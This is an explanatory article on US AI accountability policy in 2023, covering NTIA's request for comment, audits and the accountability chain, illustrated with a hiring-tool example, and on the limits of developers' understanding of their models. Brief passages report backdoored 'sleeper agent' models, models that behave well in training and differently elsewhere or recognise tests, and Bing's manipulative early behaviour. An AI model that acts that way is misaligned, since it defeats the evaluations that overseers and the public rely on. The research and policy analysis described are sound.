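# Government tools for AI risk in 2023: public comment, information requests, risk assessments and audits

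## The tools governments had and wanted in early 2023

Government tools for AI risk are the procedures that public authorities use to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, whether it could harm people, and who is responsible if it does. Most of these procedures are older than AI. Governments have long consulted the public before making rules, ordered companies to hand over documents, and required firms to undergo tests and outside audits. In 2023 several governments tried to apply these procedures to AI systems, including some that even their developers could not fully explain. A central document in that effort was a request for comment, which is a notice inviting anyone to answer a list of questions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published it in April 2023 to ask how outsiders could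 check AI systems and hold the companies behind them responsible.

### An adviser with no power over AI companies

NTIA was an unlikely place for this to start. Zhu (2022) explained to Congress in *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* that the agency advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, manages the radio frequencies that federal agencies use, and distributes broadband grants, including more than $48 billion under a 2021 law. It can assign a frequency to a federal agency and later revoke it, but it has no such authority over a private software company. Zhu contrasts it with the Federal Communications Commission, an independent regulator that writes binding rules for the communications industry, opens investigations and takes enforcement action. Congress gave the Commission $382 million for salaries and expenses for 2022, and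 gave NTIA $50 million.

NTIA could not require an AI company to answer its questions or change its products. It could collect views, write a report and advise. Some press coverage obscured this limit. IndustryWeek's *US Weighs Rules for ChatGPT-Like AI* (2023) described "U.S. regulators" as taking a first step towards new rules. Congress or an agency with powers over a particular industry would have to write any such rules. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA justified its involvement by its statutory role, its earlier policy work on the internet and privacy, and its experience in running consultations.

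The timing was partly due to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022. Shepardson and Bartz (2023), in *US begins study of possible rules to regulate AI like ChatGPT*, reported that it had more than 100 million monthly users and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. A week before the request, President Biden had said that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous, and that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe before releasing them. A technology ethics group had asked the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to stop new commercial releases of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-4. NTIA (2023) said in its press release that it was acting because AI and algorithmic systems had already led to harm in a growing number of incidents, and because people were increasingly worried about new harms that more powerful systems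 could bring.

ChatGPT is probably a better explanation for the attention NTIA's notice received than for the notice itself. The footnotes show that NTIA staff were consulting sources for it in January 2023, and one of its precedents dates from 2011, when the Federal Reserve told banks to have informed and objective people look for the limits of their statistical models. The notice names ChatGPT in only one question, about general-purpose models that other companies build into their products. Much of the rest concerns software that had influenced decisions about people for years.

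### What "autonomous systems" meant

NTIA wrote that governments, companies and civil society groups were developing tools "to mitigate the risks of autonomous systems". It did not define the phrase, which is easy to misread today, but it gave the notice a very wide scope.

NTIA took one definition of an AI system from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. It covers an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. NTIA added a category from a White House document, automated systems with "the potential to meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. It listed employment, finance, health care, education, housing and law enforcement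 among the areas where such systems were in use. This scope includes programs that rank job applicants, help decide on loans or flag patients for treatment, as well as chatbots. Read literally, it might also include a fairly simple scoring formula if the score had a large enough effect on people.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department again asked the public for information, this time through NIST and specifically about AI agents, in *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes AI agents as systems that perceive their environment, make decisions and act towards goals without constant human intervention. It lists hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of the agent, among the dangers.

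In hiring, for example, a typical screening tool of 2023 only read an application and produced a score. An agent might search for candidates, write to them, answer their questions and book the interviews. The 2023 notice would cover both, because NTIA defined its scope by the software's effect on people, regardless of how long the software runs by itself.

### Developers, deployers and what they owe

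Suppose a software vendor builds a screening tool and a chain of shops uses it to sort applications. The vendor is the developer, and the chain is the deployer, meaning the organization that uses the technology in a particular setting. They can cause harm separately or together. NTIA pointed out that a developer who trains a tool on a customer's data may be unable to tell how the customer collected that data, while the customer may use the finished tool in ways the developer never foresaw.

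The model is the component that turns inputs into outputs, here the trained program that reads an application and returns a score. The system includes everything built around the model to put it to use: the form that applicants fill in, the cut-off score, and the screen on which a recruiter sees the ranking. If one shop chain rejects everyone who scores below 50 and another rejects everyone below 80, they will turn away different people using the same model, and someone who examines only the model will miss this. NTIA thought the most useful reviews should go beyond technical questions and ask, for instance, whether it was sensible to use the technology at all.

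Two further terms, assurance and accountability, sound alike but mean different things. Assurance, in NTIA's notice, means reliable evidence, given to outsiders, that a system is legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. If the vendor shows the shop chain sound evidence that its scores predict good work and do not penalise women, it has provided assurance. Accountability requires more of the vendor. The glossary in Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which NTIA published after the consultation, describes it as the process of holding organisations answerable for the risks and harms of the AI they develop or deploy. The report also cites a more abstract account by the philosophers Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in which accountability is a relation between an agent and a forum. The agent must justify its conduct to the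 forum, which asks questions and passes judgment. A vendor that publishes favourable evidence about itself but never has to answer questions has no forum in this sense.

### Five tools, one hiring program

A government that wants to know whether the screening tool is fair can proceed in several ways.

- In a public comment round, an agency asks anyone with a view, rejected applicants as well as vendors, what checks such tools need.
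- An information demand is a legally binding order to a named company, for instance an order that the vendor hand over its records of the data on which it trained the model.
- A risk assessment is a review of what could go wrong (the tool might mark down people who left work to care for a relative), how likely that is and how bad it would be.
- In a test, an evaluator tries the tool on chosen cases, such as pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compares the scores.
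- In an audit, a reviewer, usually independent of the company, compares the tool or the company's handling of it with stated criteria, such as the standards of employment discrimination law.

In 2023 NTIA noted that official and academic documents had no standard definition of "assessment" or "audit". Often an assessment meant a company's internal review and an audit meant an external one, but NTIA's notice allowed for a company auditing itself. A year later Goodman reserved "audit" for independent evaluations.

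Governments were not starting from nothing. NTIA's notice refers to five instruments that matter for what came later:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, of January 2023, offered organisations a voluntary process for managing AI risks.
- The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, gave guidance under five headings: safety and effectiveness, discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives.
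- The European Union's draft AI Act would require developers of certain high-risk systems to show conformity with its rules before deployment.
- The EU's Digital Services Act required audits of very large online platforms.
- New York City's Local Law 144 required bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, a first in the nation according to New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026).

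These measures put few limits on the screening tool. The vendor could ignore the first two, the third was still a draft, and the fourth concerned platforms such as social networks. Only the New York law dealt directly with hiring software, and it applied in just one city.

Governments could also use existing laws that had not been written with AI in mind. US employers may not discriminate by race, sex, religion, disability or national origin, whether a manager or a program screens the applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces those rules, had issued guidance on hiring software and disability in May 2022. Two weeks after NTIA's request, the Commission and three other federal agencies said they would enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems. In hiring, officials mainly lacked a routine way to find out when a tool broke the law.

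In its press release, NTIA compared the checks it wanted for AI with financial audits, which give people confidence in a company's accounts, and with the assurance of safety that food and cars need before they reach the market. Neither comparison matched the state of AI oversight in 2023. NTIA acknowledged in its notice that financial auditors work with relatively uniform practices, whereas it expected checks on AI to vary widely in the near term and thought an agreed standard might be impossible for some qualities. Regulators can also act against unsafe cars and food, but no US authority in 2023 had powers of that kind over AI systems in general.

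### The accountability chain

NTIA explained how the tools fit together most fully in its March 2024 report, where Goodman presents accountability as a chain with three links. The first is information, which consists of documentation, disclosures, and access to the system for people outside the company. The second is evaluation, which draws on that information and includes audits and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm). Evaluation supports the third link, consequences, which can come from a court, a regulator or customers who leave.

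The chain bears on whether accountability practices can have a meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, a question NTIA asked in its 2023 notice. Goodman argues that the early links need the last one. "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," she writes, and she cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, for the similar point that an assessment is not in itself a form of accountability.

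For example, suppose the screening tool's vendor publishes a description of its model and discloses that it learned from ten years of the shop chain's own hiring decisions. A careful reader should be uneasy, because a model that learns from past decisions can pick up past prejudices, but the description does not establish that this one did. A woman rejected by the tool could read the whole description and learn nothing more about her own case.

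An evaluation can produce evidence that the vendor's description could never have supplied. In this example, an auditor obtains the shop chain's records and finds that 300 of 1,000 male applicants passed the screen, compared with 180 of 1,000 female applicants. The women's pass rate (18%) is 0.6 times the men's (30%). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. (NTIA cites a real audit of this type, in which Christo Wilson and colleagues checked a hiring vendor's claim to satisfy the rule.) But if the finding has no consequences, the shop chain can file the report and keep using the tool. Replacing the tool costs money, and the rejected women may never hear of the audit.

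Consequences do little by themselves either. The law against discrimination applied to the shop chain from the start, but somebody has to suspect a breach before they can bring a case, and an applicant may not know that software scored her. A regulator that can impose fines has much the same difficulty. Once the audit exists and reaches the right people, the applicant's lawyer has evidence, the regulator has a reason to investigate, and other shop chains have grounds to buy from someone else.

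The drawing of a chain slightly oversimplifies, because influence also runs backwards. A vendor that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep good records, so the last link can strengthen the first. Similarly, Goodman argues that government pressure would speed up the growth of the AI auditing profession, which she still considered immature in 2024. A government can therefore start on penalties before it has perfected disclosure.

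An audit requires that the relevant information exist. In one question, NTIA used hiring tools to show why it might not. A tool that a vendor has just built for one employer has no track record to examine. If other firms already use the tool, the vendor may hold data that the employer under audit lacks. Some vendors also limit what they collect about applicants to protect privacy. If nobody recorded which applicants were women, the auditor cannot calculate separate pass rates for women and men, however much access the law grants.

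## What developers did not understand about their own systems

Better records would have helped the auditor in the hiring example, but the vendor still could not have used them to explain why its model scored one applicant 41 and another 72. Similarly, the companies behind the largest AI models of 2023 could describe in detail how they had made a model but often could not explain what it did.

### How a model gets rules that nobody wrote

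A programmer could write a screening tool by hand that gives applicants ten points for each year of shop work and takes off five for a missing reference. If an applicant asks about his score, she can read the answer off the program. If a rule turns out to be unfair, she can find the line and delete it.

A trained model is made differently. The developer chooses an architecture, a fixed layout of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start with random values, so the first outputs are useless. The training program then takes an example from the data, such as an old application whose outcome the shop chain recorded, computes a prediction and measures the error. It works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and moves each one a little in that direction. After many repetitions,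 the predictions are good and the developer has a file of numbers. Those numbers may lower an applicant's score for a career break, even though nobody wrote a rule to do so.

Large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT, learn from text in the same way. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes the cycle. The network takes in a text, assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and is adjusted slightly to make the actual next word more probable in similar contexts. Developers then usually train the model further on human demonstrations, or reward it for answers that people prefer. This can change its behaviour a great deal, but the developer is still supplying examples and scores, which the same cycle of small adjustments turns into behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research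 on the inner workings of models, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Developers learn little about how a model works by reading its parameters after training. The large models of 2023 had hundreds of billions of connections between their artificial neurons, and a model may use some of them many times while processing a single piece of text. What one parameter does depends on the values of the others, so there is no single line of code behind an unwanted behavior that developers could find and delete.

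### What developers did know

Developers knew the architecture they had designed and the pipeline that collected and filtered the training data. They also knew the model's average error, and by 2023 they could forecast it surprisingly well.

The best public example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The error in question is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, averaged over a large sample. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a curve to their results:

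L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation, c is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and b is a negative number that sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. If b were −0.1, ten times the computation would remove about a fifth of the removable error. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

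The same report withholds the model's size, hardware, training computation and the construction of its dataset, citing competition and safety. That is secrecy, and a government with the right legal powers can overcome it. No legal order could extract what OpenAI itself did not know. For developers in general, that ignorance had four parts:

- They could not say which internal computation had produced a particular output.
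- They could not list in advance the abilities that a larger model would have.
- They could not say how a model would behave in situations unlike the ones they had tested.
- They could not see everything that customers did with a model, or everything that data suppliers had put into it.

Governments acknowledged some of this in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said that risks from the most capable general-purpose models arise partly because the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The "therefore" slightly overstates the link between understanding and prediction. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without understanding the computations inside it, and a researcher who understood every computation in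 a small model might still fail to foresee what a model a hundred times larger could do. Gaps in understanding and gaps in prediction need to be distinguished because they have different remedies.

### Which abilities a larger model will have

A low average error is only a rough guide to a model's particular skills. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) calls it paradoxical that overall loss is predictable while specific capabilities are not. It also argues that the predictable gains encourage companies to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictable capabilities make it hard to foresee what will happen on release. Bowman compares a company that pays for a larger model to someone "buying a mystery box".

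In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples of abilities they called emergent. Smaller models lacked these abilities and larger ones had them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

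One example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different type of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, without that redesign, and it did better than guessing. So GPT-3's developers had misjudged both why their own model failed and whether a larger model of the same type could succeed.

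In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose a task has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent (not quite true, as they concede), the chance of a wholly correct answer is p multiplied by itself five times, or p^5. A steady improvement in p then looks very different under two scoring rules:

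| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount in every row, but the share of perfect answers hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a 3% success rate will score zero on a twenty-question test about half the time. The researcher may then conclude that the model cannot do the task.

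Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3 models of several sizes with two arithmetic tasks. When they kept the models' answers fixed but gave credit for partly correct ones, scores rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping. When they added test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

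This strong result didn't end the argument. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions under three metrics, two of them continuous. Under all three, performance began to improve only once the model's loss had dropped below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes the claim that the jumps vanish and lists tasks where they remain, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures,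 such as word length and vocabulary, which would be hard to explain by one scoring rule. However, that study's findings may not carry over to large models.

Changing the metric does not always make forecasting easy either. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the incorrect answer choices. A model may raise its probability for the right answer from 20% to 30% and still fail the question because it gives one wrong answer 35%. Forecasters therefore also have to predict how the model will distribute probability among the wrong answers.

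OpenAI's attempts to forecast its models' skills had mixed results. Before GPT-4's training finished, OpenAI registered predictions of how it would perform on a set of programming problems, based on models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were good for most groups, but the worst miss was on the easiest one, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

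Its example of a capability that "remained hard to predict" was Hindsight Neglect, a task that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes in detail. The model must answer whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the examples provided first, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. The model is then given a bet with poor odds that happened to pay off. The right answer is still no, but a model that has learned the rule "winning bets are good bets" will get it wrong. Accuracy had fallen as size grew across the smaller models, so anyone extending the line would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it reversed the trend.

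Schaeffer's group offers governments some practical help, because an evaluator who gives partial credit and asks enough questions may see a dangerous skill coming before a pass-or-fail test reveals it. But all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate, since a program for breaking into a computer either works or it doesn't. Better metrics also can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Bowman notes that researchers discovered only several months after GPT-3's wide public release that it could solve harder problems if a user asked it to write out its reasoning first. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still treated it as an open question whether, and how far ahead, anyone would be able to predict new capabilities.

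### How a model behaves away from its tests

Even when developers know that a model has a skill, they may not be able to predict how the model will use it. Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot extensively before launch in early 2023, but early versions still produced what Bowman calls bizarre and manipulative behaviour in conversations with the public.

The training cycle makes such surprises likely. It rewards any set of numbers that gives good results on the training examples, and many different sets do. Two models can therefore give the same results on every case in a test but differ on the next one. In the hiring example, suppose every applicant in the training data with warehouse experience also lived near a shop. A model that scores the experience and a model that scores the postcode would look identical until the chain opened a branch in another town.

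Some failures also depend on who is asking. Bowman mentions models that more readily endorse common misconceptions when the user seems less educated. Well-educated testers writing in their normal style could miss this. He adds that more capable models are better at recognising the circumstances of their training, and so are more likely to behave as expected during training and differently elsewhere.

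Even a well-tested system can become unreliable without being modified, because its input data can change. In its 2023 notice, NTIA gave this as one reason for singling out AI for scrutiny, citing NIST's point that the data can change significantly and unexpectedly, affecting the system in ways that are hard to understand. For example, if applicants started writing their applications with a chatbot, the model screening them would be the same as before, but its old test results would be based on applications unlike the ones it now received.

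### What customers and data suppliers did

Developers lack some ordinary information that others have, such as how a customer gathered its data or uses the finished tool. NTIA also quoted NIST on risks that come from a system's interactions with other AI systems, from its operators and from its social setting.

Barez and colleagues point out that even if a developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, the model may still retrieve it if a customer connects it to online search. The developer's assurance about the model might therefore not hold for the system that the customer built.

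Developers also did not know everything in their training data, which contained text written by millions of people. While checking its results, OpenAI found that it had accidentally included parts of the BIG-Bench benchmark in GPT-4's training data. It dropped the benchmark from its reported results because a model that has already seen the questions may be repeating answers. OpenAI found the error because it knew what the benchmark looked like and could search for it, but developers cannot search this way for problems they have not thought of.

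A vendor might learn through contracts, record-keeping or legal demands for information that a shop chain has set the cut-off score at 80, but it will not learn this from advances in explaining neural networks.

### What interpretability research has changed

Most scientific effort on these gaps went into understanding models' internal computation. Bowman wrote that in early 2023 no technique could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. Methods that seemed to offer insight often proved misleading later. Asking the model did not solve the problem, because its explanation might not match the process that produced the answer.

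Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that process by studying the activity inside the network. One common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of "features", with only a few active at any moment. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name, such as negation or a chemical. They then look for circuits, the connected parts that perform a task, and test a proposed circuit by changing one part to see whether the output changes as predicted.

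By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a hidden trigger appeared. Standard behavioural tests did not reveal the hidden behaviour, but follow-up work in 2024 detected it from the models' internal activity. This was a real success, though researchers had planted the defect themselves and could check their detector against a known answer, which a regulator looking for an unknown defect could not do.

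Researchers have made much less progress on the largest models. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that even on short, simple prompts their method captured only a fraction of the computation in their model Claude, and that understanding the result took a few hours of human work for prompts of only tens of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that existing approaches give only partial explanations, and only for processes simpler than the abilities people most want explained. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. Computing demands are part of the reason, as one of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours of processor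 time on a model with nine billion parameters.

An explanation can also look complete when it isn't. One group of researchers explained how small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. A second group argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third group showed that both were incomplete, even though these were toy networks that specialists had studied closely. Autoencoders add a further risk because they only approximate the model, and an approximation can reproduce the right activity through a different mechanism. An auditor might therefore find no circuit for deception in the approximation even though the original model contains one. Barez and colleagues want researchers to state how much of the model they examined and limit their claims to that part.

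A more hopeful view attracted a lot of attention in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. A famous neuron in an older image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. He reports that with ordinary improvements in architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of such a model become easy to interpret, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

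Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings. Cammarata and these critics disagree less than their tone suggests, because someone could label most of the neurons in a model and still be unable to say how billions of interactions between them lead to a decision. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and it is too recent to base policy on. If he is right, though, the remaining work is much more tractable than most researchers believed in 2023.

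For now, an auditor with access to a model's internals might find that a feature for career breaks lowers scores. That would be valuable evidence of a fault, but the auditor could not certify that the model has no other unfair features.

### Medicines and the case for doing without explanations

A sceptic could argue that governments never needed an explanation of how AI systems work. US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970 because trials had shown its benefits and harms, though scientists still disagree about how it works. Barez and colleagues ask whether people would still need to understand an AI system's mechanism if they could guarantee its safety by other means. They report no agreement among safety researchers, but expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss.

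The sceptic has a good case on the hiring tool. The product does one task, the vendor can freeze the version, and an auditor can count who passes. The auditor can see that 30% of men and 18% of women passed without understanding the model's internals. An auditor who did understand them would still need the count, just as companies still need to test drugs with well-understood mechanisms on patients, because many of those drugs fail.

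The comparison with drugs is weaker for a general-purpose model, mainly because a drug stays the same. A tablet made next year will contain the same molecule that was tested in the trial, and a manufacturer that changes the molecule has to produce new evidence. A developer may retrain a chatbot several times a year, and a customer can change its behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions or connecting it to a new tool. Some of these changes will be harmless and others will make the old test results worthless, but it is hard to tell which without knowing how the model works.

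A drug also has a defined use. Regulators approve it for a condition, at a dose, in certain patients, so a trial can recruit people who resemble the eventual users. Doctors do prescribe outside those limits, but they know when they are doing so. By contrast, the same chatbot may draft a letter, advise on a rash and write code for a bank, and nobody can draw a representative sample of its uses because people have not invented some of them yet.

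The test itself may also change the result. Patients' expectations can affect a drug trial, so researchers hide who received the drug and who received the placebo. The problem is harder with a model that can recognise a test, because the evaluator would have to make the whole test indistinguishable from ordinary use.

A government could narrow these differences by regulating AI products more like medicines. It could approve a fixed version for a stated purpose, require new tests after significant changes, and collect reports of harm after release. That would suit a tool that ranks job applicants or flags patients for treatment, but it would remove much of what people want from a general chatbot. Barez and colleagues would let developers deploy most AI services without fully understanding them, provided the services meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for special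 cases such as high-stakes uses. Those exceptions would be difficult to apply to a general model, because its use can shift from ordinary to high-stakes within a single conversation.

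## Asking the public: requests for comment

A government can ask people what they know and what they want even if it cannot explain how an AI system works and has no power to make the developer try. A request for comment is less formal than American rulemaking, in which a regulator publishes a draft rule, invites comments and must respond to the significant ones before the rule takes effect. NTIA had not drafted a rule and did not have to respond to comments. It promised only to use them in writing a report.

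### From notice to report

NTIA's acting chief counsel signed the notice on 7 April 2023, and the Federal Register, the US government's official daily journal, published it on 13 April. NTIA also opened a docket, a public file on Regulations.gov where people could submit comments and read everyone else's. Comments were due by 12 June, 60 days after publication.

Commenters did not have to answer all 34 questions and could raise matters that NTIA had not asked about, but they were to give the number of any particular question they answered, which makes it easier to compare hundreds of answers. Omaar (2023), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), arranged her comment by question number, with headings such as 15a, on where in the supply chain to focus, and 26, on whether the lack of a federal AI law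 was a barrier. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023) opened instead with three general principles, the first of which was that several overlapping mechanisms should check whether AI systems serve the public.

Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received about 1,447 comments. Goodman later put the total at more than 1,440 unique comments. She reports that an NTIA employee read every comment, and that staff also met interested parties and followed public discussions.

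NTIA published its report on 27 March 2024, more than nine months after the deadline. In a launch speech, NTIA said the work had begun over 18 months earlier, before ChatGPT was widely known. By the time the report came out, the government had already made some of its main decisions on AI. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers in July 2023, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that October.

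### What NTIA asked

The notice divides the questions into six groups:

| Group | Questions | What NTIA wanted to know, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 1–8 | What audits and assessments are for, and whether their goals conflict |
| Existing resources and models | 9–14 | Which methods from finance, privacy or cybersecurity would suit AI |
| Subjects | 15–19 | Which company in a supply chain to examine, and at what stage |
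| Inputs and transparency | 20–23 | What records developers and deployers should keep, and for how long |
| Barriers | 24–29 | What audits cost, and who should pay |
| Policies | 30–34 | Whether one set of rules should cover every industry |

Many of these questions ask for facts or preferences, but a few are hard even in principle. In question 1e, NTIA asked whether accountability practices can have a meaningful impact without "legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds". A risk threshold is a line between acceptable and unacceptable results. In hiring, the four-fifths rule is a rough one. But suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 2 of every 1,000 test conversations. If no law sets a limit, the developer can call the result excellent, a critic can call it alarming, and the auditor has no agreed way to decide between them.

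An audit without a threshold may still be useful for comparison. If one chatbot gives dangerous advice in 9 of every 1,000 conversations and another does so less often under the same test, a careful user will prefer the second. This works only when the people who bear the risk also choose the product. A patient can switch chatbots, but a job applicant cannot switch the employer's screening tool, and the employer may not care much about the applicants it wrongly turns away. The case for an enforceable threshold is therefore stronger for hiring software than for products that people choose themselves.

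Question 4 asks whether accountability mechanisms can deal with collective risks, such as harm to the democratic process or to workers' health. An audit usually examines one system at one company, which makes some collective harms hard to see. If eight of the ten largest employers in a town buy the same screening tool, and it misreads one man's unusual career history, all eight will reject him. Each employer's audit may still show acceptable pass rates for men and women, because it measures groups of applicants and does not follow one person across employers. Someone would have to combine the records of all eight to find the problem.

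NTIA also asked, in question 2, whether audits and assessments mainly build trust among outsiders or mainly change what companies do internally, and how the answer should affect policy. The two purposes can conflict. Outsiders need to see the results, but employees may write more frankly if they expect the assessment to stay inside the company. BSA, a software industry group, told NTIA that requiring companies to publish internal assessments would make the assessments less thorough. BSA's members would benefit from keeping their assessments private, but the incentive it describes is real and is one reason to have both a confidential internal review and a separate public audit.

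Some of the goals that NTIA lists in question 3, such as preventing discrimination and protecting privacy, conflict in a similar way. To check whether a hiring tool treats racial groups equally, an auditor needs to know applicants' race, which a company trying to protect privacy might prefer not to collect. NTIA asked whether a single team or instrument could examine all the listed goals together.

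### Who answered

About 1,250 of the comments came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 came from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Of those 175, about 48% came from industry and its trade associations, 37% from advocacy groups, and 15% from universities and other research bodies. A few elected and other government officials also commented.

Individuals wrote about seven in every eight comments, but Goodman's policy analysis mostly cites organisations. This isn't necessarily bias, because a law firm that proposes a specific requirement and explains how to enforce it gives the agency more to work with than a person who writes that AI worries her. But the high number of comments from the public does not mean that the public had much influence on the result.

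The figures are also a poor guide to national opinion because the commenters were not a random sample. They had heard about the request, cared about it and had time to respond, so a well-organised group could make up a far larger share of the comments than of the population. A consultation is better for finding arguments and problems that officials have missed, since a single good comment can be enough to point one out.

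### Where commenters agreed and where they split

Goodman describes the areas of agreement as views held by a "significant plurality (if not majority)" of commenters, but she rarely gives figures. One exception is privacy, where more than 90% of the organisations noted that data protection was important for trustworthy AI.

Commenters generally wanted obligations to increase with risk. One proposed a "baseline plus" system, with minimum checks for every AI system and additional ones for riskier uses. But Goodman found two different ideas of what should count as risky, so a company and its critics could both endorse the principle while disagreeing about which products needed more scrutiny. Some commenters would look at a system's use and give extra scrutiny to anything that affects people's rights or safety. Others would look at a model's capabilities, whatever its use. A simple program that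 ranks job applicants would face heavy scrutiny under the first approach and almost none under the second. A very capable general-purpose model might face the reverse, at least until someone used it for a sensitive purpose.

Commenters also broadly supported giving evaluators better access to AI systems. They called lack of access one of the main barriers to accountability, though many wanted protection for trade secrets, personal data and security. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was testing models for dangerous abilities, thought auditors should be able to simulate what a thief could do with a stolen model. OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, warned that giving auditors the underlying data creates serious risks. It favoured tools that would let auditors get answers to specific questions without receiving all the data.

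Commenters disagreed about whether audits should be compulsory. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, wanted compulsory audits, while the US Chamber of Commerce and the Developers Alliance preferred voluntary measures. The law firm DLA Piper suggested a mixture, with compulsory checks where the risks justified them.

Licensing, which would require companies to get permission before building or releasing certain models, divided commenters less predictably. OpenAI and Microsoft supported it for the most capable models, while Engine, a group that represents startups, feared it would protect large established companies from competition. OpenAI favoured licences for future models but was content with voluntary commitments on testing before release. Several of the most important comments therefore did not fit a simple division between industry and its critics.

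### The subject that most individuals raised

Copyright was the most common concern among individuals. About 47% of them, or nearly 600 people, objected to companies training generative AI on copyrighted works without the owners' consent, payment or credit. They also worried that AI would replace creators and other workers. Some wanted a rule that developers could use a work only if its owner had opted in.

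NTIA's question 27 asked whether intellectual property might help or hinder accountability, for instance where a trade secret prevents an outsider from examining a system. The individual commenters wrote that AI companies had taken their intellectual property. NTIA had not really asked about this, but hundreds of people accepted its invitation to raise subjects missing from its list.

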